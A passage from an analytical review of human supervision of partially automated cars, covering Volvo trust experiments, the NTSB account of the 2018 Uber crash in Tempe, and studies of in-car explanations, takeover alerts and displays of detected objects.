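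Inattention still played some part. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road continuously for the last two seconds, which supports the claim that people crashed while looking at the object. But in the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who didn't crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half-hour, in which about 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road. These may have been the same people who trusted the car most, and the experiments cannot separate the effects of trust and inattention.

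A mistake by the car did not reliably correct this trust. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. One possible reason is that the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds if the driver did not intervene. Drivers who had experienced this had some reason to think that the car would correct its own errors.

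### Seeing, knowing and expecting to act

These results make it necessary to distinguish three kinds of awareness: seeing the bag, knowing that the car generally does not detect objects lying on the road, and expecting to have to steer around this bag now. The drivers who crashed in the third experiment saw the bag and had sat through a class about this limitation, but most did not expect to have to steer until it was too late.

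In Endsley's terms, these drivers had perceived the object (level 1) but wrongly projected what the car would do about it (level 3). If the researchers had frozen the drive and asked what was in the lane, most of them would presumably have answered correctly. Only a question about what the car would do next would have exposed the error, and most questions in many tests of situation awareness are about the road.

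The class probably failed to produce the right expectation because it told drivers only once, up to two weeks beforehand, that the car would miss some obstacles, and the drive then gave them half an hour of evidence that the car handled everything. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained from experience may override training. Drivers also had only a few seconds to recognise the bag as one of the objects mentioned in class and act.

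An explanation during the drive could help most by changing what the driver expects the car to do. The drivers who crashed were wrong about the car, not the road, and knowing that it was going to drive straight on would have corrected that mistake. But the car had no response to the bag to announce. A car that has failed to detect an obstacle can't display a warning about it, and can at best show the driver an empty lane. The driver then has to notice that the bag is missing from the display and work out that the car won't avoid it. A driver who already trusts the car might instead take the empty lane as confirmation that all is well.

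Explanations might also help gradually. If a display showed which objects the car detects, drivers might learn over several weeks that bags and potholes never appear on it, and so form a more accurate mental model than a class can give them. This is speculation, because the Volvo experiments didn't test it.

Koo and colleagues suggested that "how" messages such as "Car is braking" make drivers passive. Volvo's drivers left responsibility to the car after half an hour of smooth driving without hearing any such message, so reliable driving seems to be enough by itself, whatever the messages add. However, a carmaker's employees may be readier than most people to trust its cars, and an empty test track gives anyone less reason to worry.

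### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was also a Volvo XC90, fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, while an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so her task was supervision in the sense used here. The account below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

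The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
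| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement, and could not predict that she would keep walking. The system's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

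The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not signal to the operator that this second had begun. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

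The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it 23 times in about the last three minutes. A tablet in the car showed her the route and the car's movement and let her log unusual events, but it didn't warn her about the object ahead. Uber's system switched off the car's original Volvo collision warning and emergency braking while it was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with these features on, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. Even when the driver didn't respond, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

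The operator had general knowledge of the system. She had completed a three-week training course, which included practice with dummies stepping into the road, and had supervised the car around this route 73 times. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. Volvo's drivers also had general knowledge of their system, but unlike her, they were watching the obstacle.

The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because of the phone. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had not properly recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. The company had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. A few months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in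 each car, who might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian. After the crash, it restored the second person and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Calling the operator complacent is an interpretation, since nobody measured her trust in the car. Streaming television at work was also an ordinary breach of the rules, and Uber had caught 18 other operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. But she could hardly have watched a show if the car had needed correcting every minute.

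### How late an alert could have come

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of when a warning would have been in time. Suppose that the driver is attentive and takes 1.5 seconds from the alert to full braking. Suppose also that the car then slows at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which is what the Tempe police calculated it could manage on that road. The car was travelling at about 44.7 mph, or 20 metres per second. The distance it needs is the distance covered during the reaction plus the braking distance:

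20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 9) = 30 + 22 = 52 metres

At 20 metres per second the car covers 52 metres in 2.6 seconds, so the alert had to come at least 2.6 seconds before the impact for the car to stop in time. That figure depends heavily on the driver's reaction time, so a driver who reacts in one second needs only 2.1 seconds of warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later. That alert was less urgent, but with the same delay she would have needed 4.1 seconds of warning. The car did not have to stop completely, though, because the woman was walking and would have had time to get clear of a slower car.

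The system could not have met the 2.6-second deadline with an alert based on its own predictions, because at that moment it had just classified the woman as a stationary bicycle outside the car's path. It first placed her partly in the path 1.5 seconds before impact. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the system recognised the emergency, would have been too late for the driver in this example to touch the brake before impact. Volvo's own warning, at 2.5 seconds, would have come slightly too late for a full stop but would have cut the impact speed to roughly 13 mph.

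An attentive operator would not have needed any of these alerts. The NTSB found that she would have had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian throughout the last 5.6 seconds, about three seconds more than she needed. A reminder to look up might therefore have helped more than a message about the pedestrian. In the third Volvo experiment, a sound played whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds. The same rule in Tempe would have triggered a sound about 2.6 seconds before the impact, just at the deadline, and would probably have interrupted the operator several times before that.

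If Uber had shown the operator what the car was detecting, the display would have explained the car's actions faithfully but been a poor guide to the road. With this software, it would have changed from "vehicle" to "unknown object" and back, switched between the two several times within about a second, and then settled briefly on "bicycle". These classifications did determine what the car did, but none of them was right, and until 1.5 seconds before the impact, each came with a prediction that the object would stay out of the car's way. To follow the changes, the operator would have had to watch the tablet, when a glance through the windscreen would have shown a person crossing.

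The flickering did contain useful information, because it meant that the software could not make sense of something ahead. A steadier message, such as a sound and a marker for an unidentified object near the lane, could have conveyed this more than five seconds before the impact. But software that reclassifies objects this readily would probably trigger frequent false alarms, and operators might learn to ignore them.

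### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

Another remedy is to leave the driver some of the driving. The hands-on-wheel rule in the Volvo experiment did not really do this, because drivers could rest their hands on a wheel that turned by itself without steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested a stronger version at Delft University of Technology, called haptic shared control. The driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel all the time, and the driver feels the automation's steering input. They compared this with traded control, in which the automation steers alone until the driver pushes against it hard enough to switch it off, and gradually takes over again after the driver lets go.

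Twenty-four people drove in a virtual-reality simulator, overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h. Each made eight automated drives of under two minutes, four with each kind of steering. During every drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning (a silent failure), and the driver had to prevent the crash.

Drivers intervened sooner with shared control and stayed further from a collision. The difference in reaction time was large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but the researchers had to define a reaction differently for the two kinds of steering, which may account for part of the difference. The time left before a collision is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the improvement was modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

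The effect on felt responsibility was less clear. George and colleagues expected drivers to feel more responsible when they intervened more often or departed further from the automation's path, but found no evidence of either effect. In written comments, one participant reported feeling less responsible under traded control because they had disengaged from the wheel. Another felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel seemed to force them into certain moves. Drivers also reported a stronger sense of control in drives where they had reacted more slowly, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

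Some participants said that light forces on the wheel helped them understand what the car was going to do, so shared steering can work as a how message that drivers feel while keeping their eyes on the road. But it would have given Volvo's drivers little information, because the car was continuing straight and the wheel would have felt much as it had for the past half-hour. The Delft drivers also had good reason to be ready, since the researchers had warned them about collisions and the automation failed in every drive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether shared steering keeps people ready after a long period without failures, which is when Volvo's drivers were caught out.

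The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives a further reason to think that physical involvement matters. When a hazard developed, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision, though there was no consistent difference in how soon the two groups first looked at the hazard. Volvo's high-trust drivers showed much the same pattern, noticing the object as early as the others but acting later.

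Some people stay engaged after handing over the controls. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself through real traffic jams. The assessors kept monitoring the traffic and stayed physically ready to take over, and one theme in their comments was a need to understand why things were happening. However, they were experts on a short drive, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud, which makes it harder to stop paying attention.

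Even drivers who keep watching may look at the car's displays instead of the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator who had no game or other task. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and whether the car's perception of its surroundings was excellent, medium or poor. This is close to the information that Endsley thought an overseer needs. People looked consistently at the road during manual driving, but during automated driving their gaze rested for long periods on the car's displays. The study measured where people looked, not whether they intervened, and a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away. At Level 2, a driver reading such a tablet could easily miss the 2.5 seconds in which the garbage bag came back into view.

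## What to explain, and whether to say it before or after the car acts

A message naming the bag would have done little to help the Volvo drivers who crashed, because they had misjudged the car rather than the road. Messages can support any of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and can come before or after the car acts. Researchers have compared most of these options, but mainly with people who weren't supervising a car.

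### A message for each level of awareness

Avetisyan and colleagues ran the most direct test of what to explain. They recruited 340 American drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The drivers watched six videos of a simulated automated car doing something puzzling for a good reason. In one, the car entered a town and braked hard to get down to the speed limit. In another, it stopped some way before a green light because an emergency vehicle was about to pass. Each video paused partway through so the drivers could answer the three awareness questions described earlier.

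About 40 people saw no explanations. The other 300 saw explanations written for one, two or three levels of awareness, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice. In one video the car stops abruptly, and a few seconds later a pedestrian crosses the street behind a bus. The groups saw these explanations:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Level 1, perception | "Running pedestrian detected" |
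| Level 2, comprehension | The level 1 text, plus "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| Level 3, projection | Both texts above, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

These are all "why" messages, like the "Obstacle ahead" that Koo and colleagues tested. Even the level 3 text describes the danger but not what the car will do about it.

The next table gives the results and the share of the variation in scores that each effect accounts for. The awareness figure includes the comparison with the control group, while the others cover only the groups that received explanations.

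| Outcome | Significant differences | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions | Every level above no explanation | 25% |
| Trust | Level 2 above levels 1 and 3, and above no explanation | 3% |
| Workload | Level 2 above level 1 and above no explanation | 2% |
| Satisfaction | With text alone, levels 1 and 2 above level 3; at level 3, text with voice above text alone | 3% |

The effect on awareness was large, but the three levels did not differ significantly. People who read only "Running pedestrian detected" did about as well as people who read all three lines. Perhaps naming the relevant object is enough, because viewers can work out the rest.

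It is also possible that people remembered the answers from the screen. In the training video, the correct answer to the comprehension question was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", which is almost the level 2 text above. If memory of the text alone explained the scores, the level 2 and 3 groups should have scored higher than the level 1 group, since they had read more of the answers. But Avetisyan and colleagues report only a combined score for the three kinds of question, so it is hard to tell how much this memory contributed. Adding the voice also raised awareness, though it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

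Level 2 explanations produced the highest trust and the highest workload. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that this group actively interpreted what they read, and that the effort helped them trust the car. That would be encouraging, because someone who had stopped thinking about the drive would presumably report little effort. But the level 3 group read the same two lines plus a third and reported about as little workload as the control group. The differences in trust were also small, and two of the three were only just significant (p = 0.036 against level 1 and p = 0.047 against level 3). A replication is needed to show that the combination of high trust and high workload is real.

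Avetisyan and colleagues think the level 3 text added little to trust because viewers had already worked out the danger. The wording may also have mattered. Their level 3 explanations describe what would happen if the car did not act, so "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" was meant to justify the stop. A viewer could easily read it as a warning that the car was about to hit someone. That confusion might lower trust slightly in an online survey, but a supervising driver who read the same line would have to decide whether to brake.

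The car's behaviour was justified in all six videos, so people who trusted the car more were not making a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether they would have trusted the car as much if it had detected a pedestrian who wasn't there.

### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, tested timing with 32 people in a simulator built around a real Nissan saloon. Each person sat through four automated drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each:

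- In one drive, the car explained nothing.
- In another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- In another, the explanation came within a second after the action, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- In the remaining drive, the car explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

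People trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. Their ratings were higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013) or with a late one (p = 0.018). Du and colleagues report no effect size for this, but the overall test, F(3,93) = 4.81, allows an estimate:

(3 × 4.81) / (3 × 4.81 + 93) ≈ 0.13

The type of drive therefore accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in trust that remained after setting aside stable differences between people, which is close to a large effect by the usual conventions. When the researchers averaged the early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with silence (p = 0.48), so the benefit seems to have depended on when the explanation came. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

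The comparison has a problem, though, because each drive had its own set of events. With early explanations, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for an approaching police car. With late ones, it changed lanes for a police car on the shoulder and for a truck that had stopped abruptly, and it avoided a road hazard. An abruptly stopped truck may well shake people's trust more than an oversized vehicle does, regardless of when the explanation comes. Swapping the events between the drives would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the events.

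Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations and Expectations*, had already published preliminary results from eight people, apparently the first participants in the same experiment. Trust averaged 5.9 with early explanations and 5.6 in each of the other three drives. None of the differences was significant, and Haspiel and colleagues drew no conclusions. Even so, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites the eight-person report as concluding that drivers favour explanations just before an action, and Avetisyan and colleagues cite both papers in support of early explanations. The two papers probably report the same experiment, so there is less evidence than the number of citations suggests.

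The papers also differ on what participants were supposed to do. Haspiel and colleagues write that the driver was responsible for monitoring the environment, while Du and colleagues describe a Level 4 car that nobody had to monitor. In the full experiment, the researchers never asked anyone to take over, and nobody did.

An early explanation should be more useful to a supervising driver than to these participants, because it leaves time to disagree. If the motorway driver heard "Obstacle ahead. Slowing down." seven seconds before the car braked for the shadow, they could look at the road, see that it was clear and move a foot to the accelerator. But at 110 km/h the car covers about 214 metres in seven seconds, so it would have to decide to brake from that far away. Early explanations will therefore tend to accompany planned manoeuvres, such as route changes and many lane changes. Sudden braking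 will come with little or no notice when the car recognises the danger only at the last moment, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

Asking for permission would seem to suit supervision better, since the driver has to judge each action before it happens. The car that asked received lower trust ratings than the car that explained and then acted (p = 0.04), and people considered it less intelligent. When they ranked the four drives by trust, however, the two ranked about equally. Du and colleagues treat the lower rating as a drawback, which is reasonable for a car that needs no supervision. For a Level 2 car, it might be an advantage if people who trusted the car slightly less also checked its proposals more carefully. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it provides no evidence on whether they did.

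### Explaining a takeover request or an override

Many experiments on takeover requests have measured drivers' opinions rather than how well they respond. Du and colleagues contrast their result with a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which forty people had to take over from a simulated car three times. Half received an explanation of each request, but only after taking over. The explanations made people feel that they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, but had no overall effect on trust or acceptance.

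After a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell among people who received explanations but stayed the same among those who didn't. Perhaps the explanations taught them that the car couldn't handle ordinary roadworks, in which case they were right to trust it less. An explanation given after a takeover is too late to help with that one, but it could improve the driver's mental model for the next.

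*Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of information in a takeover request, the reason for the request and what the car was going to do. According to Avetisyan and colleagues, drivers found the alerts easier to use and more useful when they included what the car was going to do, with or without the reason. Drivers seem to have found the alerts less useful when they included only the reason. This fits the Level 3 experiment described earlier, in which the reason alone was the least effective explanation.

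In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) measured what forty people did while riding at 60 mph in a simulated Level 3 car and doing a visual puzzle. Six times in each of three drives, the vehicle ahead stopped at a construction zone, and the participants had to brake and steer into whichever neighbouring lane was safe. The visual request to take over was a plain red circle, a green arrow towards the safer lane, or a picture of a car approaching from behind on one side. Only the picture is an explanation in the sense used here, since it shows what the car has detected. A vibrating seat conveyed the same three kinds of content, either with the visual request or instead of it.

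Drivers reacted soonest to the plain alert, after an average of 1.45 seconds, against 1.58 for the picture and 1.61 for the arrow. At that speed, the car travels about four metres during the extra time. The time drivers took to begin steering did not differ significantly overall between the three kinds of content. When the image and vibration came at the same time, drivers manoeuvred more smoothly with the picture than with the plain alert. Their peak acceleration averaged 7.6 metres per second squared with the picture and 9.1 with the plain alert, and the higher figure is near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Chu and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra moment to plan.

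This is good evidence that an explanation can slow the first response and improve what follows. However, the outcome measures did not include the most important result, whether drivers chose the safe lane. The picture and the arrow were meant to help with that choice, and moving into an empty lane matters more than moving smoothly.

In immediate danger, future cars may be able to overrule the driver by blocking their input or taking control away. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, put 46 people through such interventions in a simulator and then showed them one of three texts. Texts that gave the reason for the car's behaviour led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than texts about who had control. So an explanation given after the car acts can still affect trust, although the study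 compared different texts, not different timings.

People judged the car's behaviour mainly by the scenario in which it intervened, and the text mattered much less. *Exploring Driver Responses to Authoritative Control Interventions in Highly Automated Driving* (2023), an earlier experiment with 18 people, likewise found that people responded better to overrides in critical scenes, and that they disliked being blocked more than having control taken away.

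In an override, the car corrects the driver who is supposed to be supervising it. If the motorway car refused to let the driver accelerate away from the lorry, the driver would lose the only way to correct its mistake about the shadow. The driver might then believe the message "Obstacle ahead" and stop trying to accelerate.

### Voice, vibration or silence

Drivers notice a signal sooner when it reaches more than one sense. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, drivers reacted in 1.38 seconds to the image and vibration together, and in more than 1.6 seconds to either one alone. Half the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise, and their results did not differ significantly from the others'. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviewed 25 studies of takeover interfaces and found that urgent sounds were associated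 with short takeover times. Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the driver's view, did not change takeover times.

Vibration works well as an alarm but is less effective at conveying detailed information. Drivers who had to work out which way to steer from seat vibrations alone took 2.9 seconds to begin, the slowest result in the experiment. Pandey's participants learned about road conditions from vibrations and played Fruit Ninja just as well while doing so, but they were not approaching a construction zone. With speech, delivery matters as well as content. In an experiment with 24 people, Wang found that drivers preferred a conversational voice and drove better with it, but giving the voice a robot body drew their eyes away from the road.

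In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa (2025) argues for adapting takeover requests to the situation. Gomaa proposes a longer warning on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, when the surroundings are complicated but there is no hazard. When there is a hazard in simple surroundings, Gomaa proposes a shorter warning on a display lower down. Like the Stanford advice on critical situations, this depends on the car judging the situation correctly.

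A car could also say nothing when the reason for its behaviour is obvious. Hamid and colleagues tested this with 41 people who rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulation of a Level 4 car. In one set of rides, a voice announced every event immediately. In the other, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and on whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. On seven-point scales, passengers found the selective voice much less of an interruption (2.1 against 3.7) but less useful (3.7 against 4.5). Average trust differed by no more than 0.01 points.

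The ratings most relevant to supervision came from passengers who were watching the road when a pedestrian crossed. They could see why the car was yielding, but still rated the announcement 4.7 for usefulness and silence 2.4. One participant said that hearing the message about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too", which a supervising driver also needs to know. People who initially trusted automated cars less tended to have a lower opinion of the selective voice.

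The headset recorded these passengers' pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Their pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres on average when the pedestrian crossed without an announcement, but narrowed by 0.06 millimetres when the voice announced the pedestrian. Perhaps people work harder to follow the road when nobody is describing it to them, as the pessimistic prediction about explanations implies. This evidence is weak, though, because pupils also respond to light and surprise, and these passengers had no duty to watch the road.

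People also seem to prefer selective explanations on real roads. In the study described in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, an experimenter stood in for part of the automated system. Participants wanted explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than a continuous account of the car's behaviour. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) also found that the need for an explanation varies with the driving scenario. This is a problem for designers because drivers have the least time for an explanation when they most want one.

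### Answering a request and catching a mistake

Few of these participants had to intervene, and those who did were responding to a request.

| Experiment | Participants' role | Did they have to intervene? | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Watched videos | No | Awareness, trust, workload, satisfaction |
| Du and colleagues (2019) | Sat in a self-driving simulator | No, but approved or refused actions in one drive | Trust, preference, anxiety, workload |
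| Körber and colleagues | Took over in a simulator | Yes, when asked | Trust, acceptance, felt understanding |
| Du and colleagues (2021) | Took over from a Level 3 car | Yes, when asked | Ease of use, usefulness |
| Chu and colleagues | Took over in a simulator | Yes, when asked | Reaction time, steering, smoothness |
| Dixon and colleagues | Had their control blocked or taken away | No, the car intervened | Understanding, trust, reliance, gaze |
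| Hamid and colleagues | Rode as passengers | No | Interruption, usefulness, trust |

The results on how long drivers take to decode a message probably carry over best to supervision. A driver who has to interpret a picture before acting will lose a fraction of a second at any level of automation. That delay could matter for someone who reacts as late as Volvo's high-trust drivers did.

Higher trust can't count as a benefit in the same way. It makes people more willing to use a car that needs no supervision, which is the kind most of these researchers were studying. At Level 2, an early explanation that raises drivers' trust could make them slower to correct the car, as trust seems to have done on Volvo's test track, unless it also helps them recognise when the car is wrong. None of these experiments tested that.

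The gain in awareness is more promising. Avetisyan and colleagues' participants had no other task, so they could watch each video throughout, as a supervisor should. Those who saw explanations still answered more questions correctly than those who didn't. The bus scene shows why, since the car had detected someone the viewer might easily have missed. But a driver's supervision matters most in the opposite case, when the driver can see something the car has missed or misread. A message about what the car has detected can expose a misreading if the driver compares it with the road, but it can't point out something the car has missed altogether, such as Volvo's bag.

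Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, ran simulator experiments on partial automation (Level 2) as well as Level 3, and found that information about the automation raised trust and acceptance, especially when drivers heard what manoeuvre the car was making. Trust was again the main outcome, and it is unclear whether the better-informed Level 2 drivers would have caught more errors. Kim also found that people on real roads in a car with several levels of automation became confused about mode changes. A driver who is unsure which mode is active may hear "Slowing down" without realising that they need to check whether the car should slow down.

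## Showing what the car sees and plans when it fails without warning

A Level 2 car needs its driver most when its software does not detect its own mistake. *PADA-AD Test*, a paper on a standard method for testing how well drivers take over, describes two such silent failures. The automation can keep driving towards an object it has missed or switch off without warning.

The car cannot warn of an object it has missed, but a display of what its software is working from can still reveal the error to the driver. Suppose the windscreen display draws a box around every pedestrian the car has detected. A driver who sees a pedestrian without a box can tell that the car has missed them and probably won't brake. A line showing the car's planned path would reveal the same error by running straight through the pedestrian. The two kinds of display would expose somewhat different errors:

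| Error | Display of detected objects | Display of planned path |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses a pedestrian | No box around the pedestrian | Line runs through the pedestrian |
| The car takes a shadow for an obstacle | Box around empty road | Line stops short of the shadow |
| The car detects a pedestrian but plans badly | Nothing unusual | Line runs through the pedestrian |
| The car drifts off its planned path | Nothing unusual | Line stays in the lane while the car leaves it |

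The driver has to compare the display with the road to notice these failures. This is easiest when augmented reality places the box marking a pedestrian over that pedestrian in the driver's view. Even then, a missing box is easy to overlook because nothing flashes or appears when the system fails, and the display doesn't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

### Earlier displays of limits and uncertainty

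Researchers first tried showing drivers how close the automation was to its limits, or how uncertain it was, without showing what it had detected.

In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. They had 48 people drive with it in a simulator. Their first experiment compared separate warnings with a continuous display of how close the system was to its operating limits. The system can brake only so hard, for example, so a driver who sees it approaching that limit can brake before it gets there.

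Drivers with continuous feedback more often responded proactively to failures, relied on the system more appropriately and understood it better. In a second experiment, combining pictures and sounds worked better than using either alone. These results are valuable because they concern intervention and the drivers were responsible for the car throughout. However, unlike Level 2 drivers, they also had to steer, which gave them an extra reason to watch the road. Seppelt and Lee add that the benefits depend on keeping the display's visual and attentional demands low.

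Two experiments from 2013 displayed the automation's uncertainty to people who were also doing other tasks. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed a face with an uncertain expression on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. When the automation failed, drivers with this display kept a longer time to collision. They also had better situation awareness and trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the automation could cope. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* (2019) that people with the bars looked away from the road longer than people without them but still took over faster. They also trusted the automation less.

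Looking away for longer was reasonable for people with other tasks, but a Level 2 driver who did the same would be poorly prepared to respond if the bars were wrong.

Kunze and colleagues tested a more unusual display, an animated heart that beat faster as the car's uncertainty rose. Thirty-four people searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove them at 70 mph for 20 minutes through intermittent fog. The displayed heart rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear conditions to 140 when visibility fell below 91 metres, about three seconds of driving at that speed. The display also flashed red at each increase. Near the end, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

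People with the heart display answered more SAGAT questions correctly (p = 0.037) and took over more safely. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for people without the display, although they did not react significantly sooner. Their trust fell as the fog thickened, and they shifted about 22 per cent of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The other group could see the same fog through the windscreen, but neither their trust nor their monitoring changed significantly with it. The display therefore seems to have directed people's attention to a risk they could already see.

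The display also had drawbacks. People spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the heart before the takeover request, and reported more effort. They disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people miss changes in such displays after prolonged monitoring. A later version by the same team used a strip of light and a vibrating seat instead, and left people more attention for the road.

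A more basic limitation of an uncertainty display is that a car can show only the uncertainty it calculates. Kunze and colleagues set the heart rate according to the fog, so it always matched the danger. But if a real car fails silently by missing an object completely, as the Volvo missed the garbage bag, it may calculate no uncertainty about that object, and the heart would beat slowly until the collision.

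### Displays of detected objects

Mark Colley and other researchers at Ulm University argued that abstract symbols such as faces and bars don't show people what the car is uncertain about. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of an alternative, which coloured in the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that a car had detected. In the first, 32 people watched short videos of a simulated drive in which the colouring was perfect. In the second, 41 people watched footage of a real drive through Ulm with and without colouring. Recognition software produced this colouring, which flickered and contained mistakes.

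With the real footage, self-rated awareness on the SART questionnaire rose from 16.6 to 21.0 when people saw the colouring, a large effect. Trust was almost identical, averaging 3.31 without the colouring and 3.32 with it. This looks attractive for supervision, since drivers would feel better informed without becoming more trusting.

Some participants' views differed from the average. One person wrote that the colouring "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the car more without it, but on average participants rated the car's recognition higher when they could see the colouring, including its mistakes. A participant in the first study felt safer and more in control with the colouring, and without it had been "alert at every encounter". That participant was a passenger and could relax, whereas a supervising driver is supposed to stay alert.

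Colley and colleagues expected people who felt more aware to be less inclined to take over from the car. They counted this as a benefit because the automation could then keep driving. That is reasonable for the highly automated cars they studied, but at Level 2 the same link would mean that a higher SART score could predict more passivity.

The team's later studies did not clearly repeat the gain in awareness. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, showed each of 216 Americans one of eight versions of a real drive. The versions covered every combination of three kinds of information: what the car had detected, what it predicted other road users would do, and the path it planned to take. Overall self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the eight groups (p = 0.51), although showing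 detections raised the understanding part of the score.

The evidence on whether showing the car's planned path raises trust is contradictory. In the 2022 study, trust was lower with the path than without it (3.11 against 3.54 out of 5). But *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) found that showing the path raised trust among 238 people who watched another real drive. One possible reason is that the researchers drew the path by hand in 2022 but used the output of real planning software in 2023, which may have looked more convincing. The 2023 paper also tested twelve designs for displaying paths in a separate simulation with 280 people, and found no significant differences in awareness or trust compared with no display.

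Reviews have added to the confusion. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that showing the planned path raised trust, but the study it describes appears to be the 2022 one, in which showing the path lowered trust. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same study more accurately, reporting that combined displays sometimes reduced trust.

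All these participants watched videos of cars they did not have to supervise, and the researchers measured how people felt about the ride. To find out whether such displays help drivers catch a failure that comes without warning, researchers had to let them intervene.

### Six silent failures in one drive

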